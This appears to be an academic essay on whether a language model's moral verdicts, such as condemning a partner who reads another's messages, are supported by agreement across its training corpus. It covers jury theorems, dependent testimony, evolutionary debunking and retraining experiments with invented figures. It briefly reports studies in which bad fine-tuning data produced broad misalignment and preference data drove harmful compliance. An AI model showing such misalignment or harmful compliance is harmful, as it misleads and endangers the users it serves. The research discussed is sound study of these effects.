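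| Correlation between documents | Equivalent independent documents | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 999 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 55% |

The last column is a rough approximation that treats the share of correct votes as normally distributed. When $r$ is 0.01, that share has a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.05. One half is then 0.4 standard deviations below the mean, and about 66% of a normal distribution lies above that point.

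A correlation of 0.01 may be optimistic. Suppose that writers are independent on any one question, but that the share $c$ who get it right varies from question to question. The correlation is then

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(c)}{p(1-p)}$$

For $r$ to be 0.01, the share of writers who are right must have a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points across questions. If the standard deviation were 20 points, so that 72% of writers were right on some questions and 32% on others, $r$ would be 0.16 and the million documents would provide about as much evidence as six independent ones.

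The average and the correlation don't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose 57% of writers are right on half of all questions and 47% on the other half. The average is 52% and the correlation 0.01, as before, but the majority of a million writers is right only half the time, which is worse than a single writer. If instead 51% are right on 25 of every 26 questions and 77% on the remaining one, the average and the correlation are the same, but the majority is almost always right. Kaniovski (2008) shows how to calculate the highest and lowest probabilities of a correct majority for a given level of competence and dependence. He also finds that enlarging a jury with positively correlated votes can make it less accurate until it reaches a certain size.

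A more realistic theorem assumes that votes are independent once we hold fixed all the circumstances the voters share. It also assumes that the voters' chance of being right, given those circumstances, is at least as likely to exceed one half by any given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. Larger groups are then more reliable, but only up to a ceiling. Leaving aside circumstances that favour neither answer, the ceiling is the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth. Agreement among a million writers therefore can't make up for a piece of evidence they all lack.

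In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, which has the same title as the encyclopedia entry, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the infallibility of huge groups "an artifact of unjustified premises". They identify a tension between the premises of most jury theorems. To make independence plausible, we have to hold fixed all the evidence and assumptions that voters share. But some combinations of shared evidence and assumptions will mislead most voters, so we can no longer assume that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

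Writers who discuss a question become more alike, but they may also become better judges of it. Suppose discussion raises the correlation from 0.01 to 0.05 and the average writer's chance of being right from 52% to 60%. A million documents would count as only about 20 independent ones, yet by the same approximation the majority would be right about 82% of the time, up from 66%. Anyone who discounts agreement because writers influenced one another also has to consider how that influence affected their judgment.

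### Copies, followers and witnesses

Philosophers who study testimony disagree about whether dependent believers add any evidence at all. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), considers a guru whose disciples accept whatever he says. Once we know the guru's opinion $H$, a disciple's agreement is further evidence only if

$$P(\text{disciple agrees} \mid \text{guru believes } H,\; H) \;>\; P(\text{disciple agrees} \mid \text{guru believes } H,\; \text{not } H)$$

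A disciple who would agree with a preacher whether or not the preacher was right adds no support for the preacher's verdict, and neither does a website that automatically copies the sermons. An editor who reprints only the sermons she finds convincing might add some.

Jennifer Lackey, in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), objects that few believers are as passive as the disciples. People who all rely on one source can each check whether it is trustworthy and watch for evidence against it, so she thinks their numbers can still add evidence. For a training corpus, which side is right depends on how documents spread. A repost adds some evidence if someone shared the column because it is sound, but very little if they shared it because it is funny. Neither the text nor an influence score usually shows why a column was reposted.

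An example that Longworth takes from the historian Eric Hobsbawm shows the value of an independent source. A community in the Peruvian Andes has disputed the ownership of some pastures since the late sixteenth century, and in each generation older men have shown boys where the old boundaries ran. Today's villagers may well know that the land is theirs. But if they all learned it from the same chain of teaching, an outsider would learn little by asking another hundred of them and could learn a great deal from a sixteenth-century deed.

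More sources help most when each adds new evidence, as when several doctors run separate tests on one patient. Even then, something unusual about the patient's body could make every test misleading. Writers who describe what happened after they read a partner's messages are somewhat like these doctors, since each reports on a different relationship, while those who repeat that snooping is wrong are reinterpreting existing evidence.

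### Whether training counts judgments

All these results concern people who answer the same question, but much of a training corpus contains no answers to moral questions. A novel may contain a husband's excuse for opening his wife's letters, and a news report may quote a stalker. Even an author who condemns snooping has to describe it, and a clumsy defence of snooping might make the model more likely to condemn it. A positive influence score therefore doesn't show that a document's author endorsed the verdict.

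Pretraining doesn't take a majority vote either. Suppose that a share $q$ of the texts that tell a story like this one go on to condemn the act, and the rest go on to excuse it. If the model assigns condemnation a probability $m$, its average loss on the next part of the text is

$$-q\log m-(1-q)\log(1-m)$$

The loss is lowest when $m = q$, so training pushes the model to reproduce the proportion of condemnations in the text. If 52% of the texts condemn the act, a model with the lowest possible loss outputs a condemnation 52% of the time.

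This removes most of the benefit that Condorcet's theorem promises. A user who samples one answer is in effect consulting one writer at random, so if 52% of the texts are right, the answer is right 52% of the time, whether the corpus contains a hundred texts or a million. To get something like a majority vote, the user must take the model's most probable answer or compare many samples. The proportion also reflects the amount of text, so a copied sermon counts once for each copy. Later training can move the probability far from this proportion, so a model that condemns snooping 90% of the time need not have learned from a corpus in which 90% of the texts condemn it.

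Preference training comes closer to collecting judgments, but annotators choose the response they think is better overall. They may prefer one that condemns snooping because it is clearer or more polite. Some developers use a language model to make these choices, and if one model makes them all, a set of 378,000 preference pairs reflects only that model's opinions.

The analogy with voting is weakest for a new case. Suppose someone asks whether it is wrong to have a chatbot guess a partner's mood from their typing speed. If no writer in the corpus has considered this question, the model's verdict does not repeat any writer's testimony. The model may have combined a widely shared view about what is private with another about when breaching privacy is wrong.

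Theorists of group decisions study a similar method, in which a group votes on the premises of an argument and then accepts whatever follows from them. The method works well when people judge the premises better than the conclusion. But if the majority has an independent 66% chance of being right about each of two premises, it is right about both only 44% of the time. If a premise is false, the conclusion might still be true, but the agreement would not be a good reason to believe it. A model also has to combine the premises correctly, and the number of writers who accept them doesn't show that it has.

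### Surviving the removal of each group

A defender could claim more modestly that the verdict doesn't depend on any one body of text. Suppose a researcher divides the relevant documents into advice forums, fiction, religious writing and philosophy, and retrains the model four times, leaving out one group each time. If the probability of condemnation stays near 0.90 in all four runs, the groups may be redundant, and the verdict could have support from several independent lines of evidence, which philosophers of science call robust support.

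The four runs alone can't show that the verdict has four separate supports, because the model might be able to reach it from any two groups but not from one. The researcher should therefore also test whether each group is enough on its own.

The value of their agreement depends on how independent the groups are. Suppose a model trained on one group has a 0.7 probability of condemning an act that is wrong and a 0.4 probability of condemning one that is not. If it condemns snooping, the odds that snooping is wrong increase by a factor of 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. Starting from even odds, that gives a probability of 64%. If four models with independent errors all condemned snooping, the odds would be multiplied by 1.75 four times, giving about 90%. If the groups were so dependent that all four models always agreed, the probability would stay at 64%.

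For this kind of independence, the researcher would have to separate the documents by group and remove overlaps, such as sermons quoted in forums and forum posts quoted in novels. Even then, many forum writers may have had religious parents, and philosophers often test their theories against everyday opinion. Training can also introduce dependence. If all the models go through the same preference training, their agreement may come from that stage and provide no evidence about the four groups.

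Measuring the remaining dependence is difficult. Two groups may agree because both are accurate, so a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that they share errors. The researcher needs to know whether one group tends to be wrong when another is, and that requires moral questions with settled answers. Probabilities such as 0.7 and 0.4 would have to come from those questions, and applying them to snooping would assume that snooping resembles the settled cases.

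The researcher should also check that the models can reach the opposite verdict, because a model that condemns everything will condemn snooping whatever text it trained on. Each model's condemnation of snooping is more informative if the model also accepts reading the messages with the partner's permission.

Surviving the removal of some sources isn't enough to vindicate a verdict. Paulo and colleagues produced misalignment with bad career advice, and it survived the removal of a random fifth of the examples. That gives no reason to think the advice was good. Random parts of one dataset are far from independent, and the researchers measured broad misalignment, not moral verdicts. But the result shows that a behaviour can survive such removals because its sources share the same fault.

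The verdict's survival across sources is more useful against a critic who says the model condemns snooping only because of religious teaching. If a researcher removes religious passages from the forums, the fiction and the philosophy, trains a separate model on each, and finds that all three condemn snooping, the critic's explanation fails as stated. The critic could still reply that secular writers inherited the judgment from a religious culture, and removing documents by group can't rule that out.

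## Mixed origins and errors shared by the whole corpus

A critic who says that secular writers inherited their judgment from a religious culture has changed the argument. The original claim was that the verdict on snooping came from one group of documents, while the new claim is that it came from an influence on all of them, which also casts doubt on other verdicts that those writers share. Philosophers distinguish selective debunking, which targets some moral beliefs and relies on others, from global debunking, which targets them all.

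### Selective and global debunking

Both kinds of argument have a causal premise and an epistemic premise, but differ in how many beliefs the causal premise covers. Kahane calls a process that doesn't track the truth "off track".

The global arguments start from evolution. Richard Joyce, as Kahane reports, points out that accounts of how humans evolved a moral sense never assume that any moral belief is true. Charles Darwin imagined that if people had evolved to be more like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Joyce concludes that we have no grounds for our moral beliefs, though he thinks we may have practical reasons to keep morality as a fiction.

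Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection has influenced human values thoroughly but indirectly. It favoured basic tendencies, such as a pull towards feeding our offspring or helping those who have helped us. These tendencies, together with culture, history and reasoning, then shaped people's considered judgments. As evidence, she cites judgments that recur across periods and cultures. One is that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and creatures who believed the reverse would have left fewer descendants.

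Street's dilemma is for realists, who hold that some moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If natural selection had no relation to those truths, it pushed human values around as wind and tides push a boat, and only luck could have made those values match the truths. A realist could answer that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths. Street thinks a better explanation is that judging one should return favours helped people reproduce by making them return favours, whether or not the judgment was true. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't require independent moral truths.

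Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the realist's answer fail. Street herself takes the dilemma as a reason to reject realism, not to accept scepticism, and favours a view on which moral truth depends on what people value.

### An origin that nobody can isolate

A selective debunker has to find an off-track cause that explains the belief, which is harder when influence is diffuse. If the verdict stays the same when each group is removed from the corpus in turn, a debunking argument based on any one group fails.

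A defense of the model's verdict that relies on one particular source fails on the same evidence. Someone who credits the verdict to careful philosophical argument has to explain why the model still reaches it without philosophical texts in its training data.

Both sides can use a claim about a kind of process. Kahane says that no particular evolutionary explanation has to be true, as long as some such explanation probably is. Similarly, a critic who doesn't know whether a verdict came from gossip columns, melodramas or chain letters could still debunk it if there is good reason to think them all unreliable about marriage. But the more sources the critic has to distrust, the more other verdicts are at risk, probably including some that the critic relies on.

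Kahane also describes an intermediate result. If off-track influence is stronger on some beliefs than others, and we can roughly gauge how much, our justification for each belief should fall in proportion. Applying this to a model would require knowing what share of the influence came from off-track sources. When groups of documents interact, that share has no single value, because it depends on the rule for dividing their joint effect.

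### Verdicts without a known history

Someone might object to the verdict because we have no good account of its origin. Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* discusses Street's comparison between learning a fact about an American president at school and acquiring the same belief from a hypnotist. The hypnotised person has no reason to think that the process would produce a true belief. According to Street, a person who has no good reason to think a belief is true can't rationally keep it. A verdict of unknown origin would seem to be in the same position as the hypnotised person's belief.

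Vavova argues that this principle leads to a much wider scepticism. A reason for trusting a set of beliefs has to be independent of those beliefs to avoid circularity. But nobody has an independent reason to trust perception as a whole, because we can test one sense only by relying on others. The principle would therefore undermine the observations behind evolutionary theory too.

Vavova defends a weaker principle, that we can't rationally keep a belief if we have good reason to think it is mistaken. Without such a reason, we may keep the belief, and failing to trace a verdict to its source is no evidence against it. Vavova still requires the evidence of error to be independent of the belief. She notes that Roger White questioned such requirements in 2010, and that philosophers have said little about what counts as independent.

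Vavova writes about people deciding whether to revise their own beliefs, whereas someone who consults a language model is deciding whether to rely on a source. It's reasonable to want a reason before trusting an unfamiliar thermometer, and this doesn't lead to general scepticism, because we can check the thermometer against others. A user can likewise test a model on moral cases she is sure about. If it does well on cases like the one at issue, being unable to trace the origin of its verdict gives her little extra reason to doubt it. Without such a test, she has little reason to rely on the verdict, but also no reason to think it false.

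### A reliable group and a distorting group

A verdict can also have good and bad sources at once. Suppose one group of documents contains first-hand accounts by people who read a partner's messages or whose partner read theirs, and these accounts are a reliable guide to whether snooping is wrong. The other group contains old marriage manuals, which condemn a wife for reading her husband's letters because they hold that she has no right to question him. A researcher trains four models and asks each about a wife who secretly reads her husband's messages and about a husband who secretly reads his wife's. The table gives invented probabilities that each model condemns the snooper.

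| Training data includes | Condemns the wife | Condemns the husband |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither group | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| First-hand accounts only | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Marriage manuals only | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Both groups | 0.90 | 0.88 |

For the wife, the two groups are redundant, so removing either one hardly changes the verdict. Philosophers judge cases like this by whether a belief is well founded, which Bondy and Carter, in *Well-Founded Belief*, define as being properly held on the basis of good reasons. A belief isn't well founded if someone has good reasons for it but holds it for bad ones.

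The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* compares a belief with two sufficient reasons to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the centre, where either the four or the one could hold it up. Such a belief normally rests on both reasons. The entry also describes Kevin McCain's test, on which a belief rests on a set of reasons if each of them directly and actually causes it and together they would sustain it without any other direct cause.

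The encyclopedia's example has two good reasons, but McCain's test also applies when one reason is good and the other is bad. If both groups actually contributed to the verdict on the wife, the verdict passes the test for each, and so has a good basis and a bad one. *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?* quotes William Alston's view that a belief is justified if and only if it rests on an adequate ground. Read literally, this condition requires only one adequate ground, so someone who thinks a bridge is unsafe because of an engineer's report and also because of her horoscope seems to meet it.

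However, retraining can't show that both groups actually contributed. Suppose the model was trained on the manuals early and had learned to condemn the wife before it reached the accounts. The accounts might then have had little effect on this verdict, although they would have been enough to produce it without the manuals. The four models could still give exactly the probabilities in the table.

Philosophers disagree about whether a belief can rest on a backup of this kind. Marshall Swain's theory allows it, roughly when the backup would have caused the belief if the actual causes had been absent. McCain's theory requires an actual cause. Swain wanted to accommodate Keith Lehrer's example of a lawyer whose faith in a card reading convinces him that his client is innocent of a murder. The lawyer then finds a sound but complicated argument for the same conclusion, though only the cards can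 overcome his wish to believe that the killer has been caught. Lehrer thinks the argument can still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagrees, because the cards alone determine the belief. A researcher could look for a backup in a model by checking when the verdict appeared in versions saved during training.

These theories concern reasons in a person's mind, but a training document is more like part of an upbringing. A researcher can vary the case to find out which considerations the finished model responds to. The model trained on both groups condemns the husband with probability 0.88. This can't be explained by the manuals, so what the model learned from the accounts affects at least some of its verdicts.

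A user may learn nothing from the verdict on the wife, even if it has a good basis. Suppose training on the accounts leads a model to condemn 90% of acts that are wrong and 20% of acts that aren't, while training on the manuals leads it to condemn any wife who checks up on her husband. Suppose also that a model trained on both groups condemns her if either group would have led it to. That model would condemn her whether or not she did anything wrong, so its verdict is no evidence that she did. If a model trained only on the accounts condemns her, the odds that she acted wrongly increase by a factor of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which raises the probability from 50% to 82% if the odds were even to begin with.

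The verdict is harder to defend if the groups are complementary. Suppose the model learns from the accounts only that secret reading makes people feel betrayed, and from the manuals only that a wife must never make her husband feel betrayed. It needs both premises to condemn the wife, and the one from the manuals is bad. By McCain's test, the verdict doesn't rest on the accounts alone, because the model wouldn't reach it without the manuals.

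Kahane requires that an off-track process leave no room for truth-tracking processes to contribute, and the accounts do contribute here. That requirement seems too strict for this case, since a good premise can't support a conclusion that also depends on a bad premise. But Kahane also distinguishes whether a belief is justified from whether it could be justified. A defender could reach the same verdict by replacing the manuals' rule with a better one, such as that nobody should betray a partner's trust.

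### Errors in every group

Removing a group of documents can reveal an error only if the remaining groups don't share it. Suppose a model trained on group $g$ gives an act a score $y_g$ for how wrong it is, and write

$$y_g = t + b + e_g$$

where $t$ is the correct score, $b$ is an error that all the groups share, and $e_g$ is the group's own error. The difference between two groups is then

$$y_g-y_h=e_g-e_h$$

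The shared error $b$ cancels out when groups are compared, so the comparison can't reveal it. Averaging over many groups can reduce the effect of their separate errors but doesn't change $b$.

Suppose that the correct score for ignoring a starving child in a distant country is 7 out of 10, and that an evolved indifference to strangers lowers every group's score by 4. Models trained on four different groups give scores of 3.4, 2.6, 3.2 and 2.8. These scores are within a point of each other and average 3.0, but all of them are about 4 points too low. The example assumes that there is a correct score, as evolutionary debunking arguments do.

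Derek Parfit, whom Kahane quotes, thinks that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude usually doesn't affect whether the attitude is justified. But it does mean that we can't treat everyone's agreement as evidence for the attitude, because everyone would have it whether or not it was justified. Kahane thinks this is too weak, because debunking an intuition normally leaves a belief unjustified if the belief has no other support.

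Researchers have no text by authors with a different evolutionary history to use for comparison. Synthetic documents don't help, because they come from models that learned from human writing.

Cultural errors should be easier to find, because cultures differ. A researcher could train models on text from different centuries or languages and look for verdicts that change. This works only if the corpora differ on the moral question being tested. Ceron and colleagues compared four pretraining corpora and found very similar policy stances in them, so comparing models trained on those corpora would reveal little about the effect of their shared political leaning. A political leaning need not be an error, and the study didn't measure moral verdicts, but a moral error common to all four corpora would be just as hard to detect this way.

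It's also unclear whether evolution explains the verdict on snooping. Humans may have evolved to value loyal allies and therefore condemn secret surveillance, or to guard their mates and therefore excuse it. Vavova remarks that there can seem to be an evolutionary story for any belief, so having one for this verdict is weak evidence. Kahane makes a related objection to the global argument. Moral beliefs vary so much between cultures and periods that a straightforward evolutionary explanation of them all is extremely implausible.

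### Third factors

An evolutionary origin doesn't have to count against morality. In *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, Sinclair distinguishes pessimists, who think an evolutionary account undermines moral practice, from optimists, who think it vindicates some moral claims or gives us reason to continue the practice.

David Enoch defends realism by assuming that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection gave people beliefs that help them survive, and if survival is good, many of those beliefs will be true. Philosophers call this a third-factor account because a third thing connects our beliefs to the moral truths, although neither causes the other. Erik Wielenberg's version assumes that people have rights. A similar account of snooping might assume that cooperation is good. If being able to confide in others helped our ancestors cooperate, an evolved disapproval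 of people who betray confidences would tend to be correct.

Street objects that such replies assume the beliefs that the debunking argument questions. Vavova has some sympathy with this objection. Ronald Dworkin suggests that we could count ourselves lucky that our adaptive beliefs are also true. Vavova compares this to a dogmatist dismissing all contrary evidence as misleading.

But Vavova argues that the debunker needs moral assumptions too. To show that evolution is a poor guide to morality, the debunker has to show that adaptive beliefs differ from true ones. Suspicion of people who look different, for example, may have been adaptive but is wrong. Calling it wrong is a moral judgment. If the debunker can rely on that judgment, the realist can rely on the judgment that pain is bad. If neither can rely on any moral judgment, then for all they know morality could be about anything, so they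 can't estimate how likely our moral beliefs are to be mistaken.

This is a strong reply to the global argument, but it doesn't rule out errors shared by the whole corpus. A third-factor account is only as reliable as the moral assumption it starts from. People who assumed that their own tribe's dominance was good could use the same reasoning to justify hostility to outsiders. In the example of the starving child, a defender who assumes that caring mainly about those nearby is good could conclude that the average score of 3 is correct and that there is no shared error.

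### Correcting intuitions by reasoning

Another reply is that reasoning can correct the errors we inherit. Michael Huemer thinks studying evolution can help us identify biases in our moral judgments and correct for them. William FitzPatrick argues that people may have reached some moral beliefs by reasoning well about morality, so evolution need not fully explain those beliefs.

Street accepts that reflection has greatly changed human values, but she argues that we can assess moral judgments only by using other moral judgments. If natural selection has led most of them astray, the judgments we use in reflection are likely to be mistaken too.

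Kahane uses a different example against Peter Singer, who holds that a rational intuition independent of evolution supports impartial concern for everyone. A man spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his garden, and someone objects that his own grass is nothing special, so he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, so is counting more of it. Likewise, if an evolutionary explanation debunks our concern for family and friends, extending that concern to everyone doesn't make it justified.

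Reasoning can do more if some beliefs are less contaminated than others. Suppose we judge that a nearby child's need matters more than a distant child's, but can find no morally relevant difference between them. We then have reason to think we've made a mistake. We could become consistent by caring equally about both children or by caring about neither, and to choose between these, we need another moral belief that we have more reason to trust.

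A language model also learned from the corpus how to argue, so asking it to reflect on a verdict doesn't provide an independent check. The model might still notice inconsistencies that individual writers missed.

### A group with a known distortion

The more beliefs a debunking argument targets, the weaker it can be, because we need some beliefs outside its target to recognise the error. Vavova calls this the "Inverse Rule of Debunking". She cites studies in which people were much more likely to favour job candidates with stereotypically white names than candidates with stereotypically black names and otherwise identical CVs. Anyone who thinks that a candidate's name is irrelevant has good reason to distrust such preferences, whatever their evolutionary origin.

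Joshua Greene offers a selective argument that does rely on evolution. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save five. Greene suggests that humans evolved a strong aversion to violence at close range but no similar aversion to indirect ways of killing, which are more recent. Singer adds that it makes no moral difference how long a way of killing has existed. Both use this explanation to argue against the intuition that pushing is wrong and for utilitarianism.

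Vavova replies that the evolutionary explanation is either unnecessary or undermines too much. If we already believe that there is no moral difference between pushing a person and pulling a lever, we can conclude that something is wrong with our intuitions without appealing to biology. If we do need biology, the same kind of explanation also threatens the concern for others from which utilitarians start.

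Removing groups of documents probably couldn't test Greene's explanation either, since an evolved aversion to close-range violence would influence every kind of writing. The method is better suited to distortions that affect only some of the documents.

It can also provide information that the verdicts alone do not. In another invented example, a model condemns a wife who reads her husband's messages with probability 0.90, but a husband who reads his wife's with probability only 0.30. The difference is suspicious, but the model could be too harsh on wives or too lenient on husbands. If retraining without the marriage manuals gives 0.30 for both, the harshness towards wives depended on the manuals. If it gives 0.90 for both, the leniency towards husbands depended on them. The critic then knows which verdict to question, although the other could still be wrong.

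The critic also needs independent evidence that the manuals are unreliable, such as errors on more settled questions like whether a husband may hit his wife. Disagreeing with their view of snooping isn't enough, because that is the question at issue.

Xiao and Aranguri's experiment on preference data comes close to this kind of test. Most of the pairs they linked most strongly to harmful compliance were data errors, so there was a reason to distrust those pairs apart from their effect on the model. But they measured compliance, not moral verdicts, and a model may help with an act it would judge wrong.
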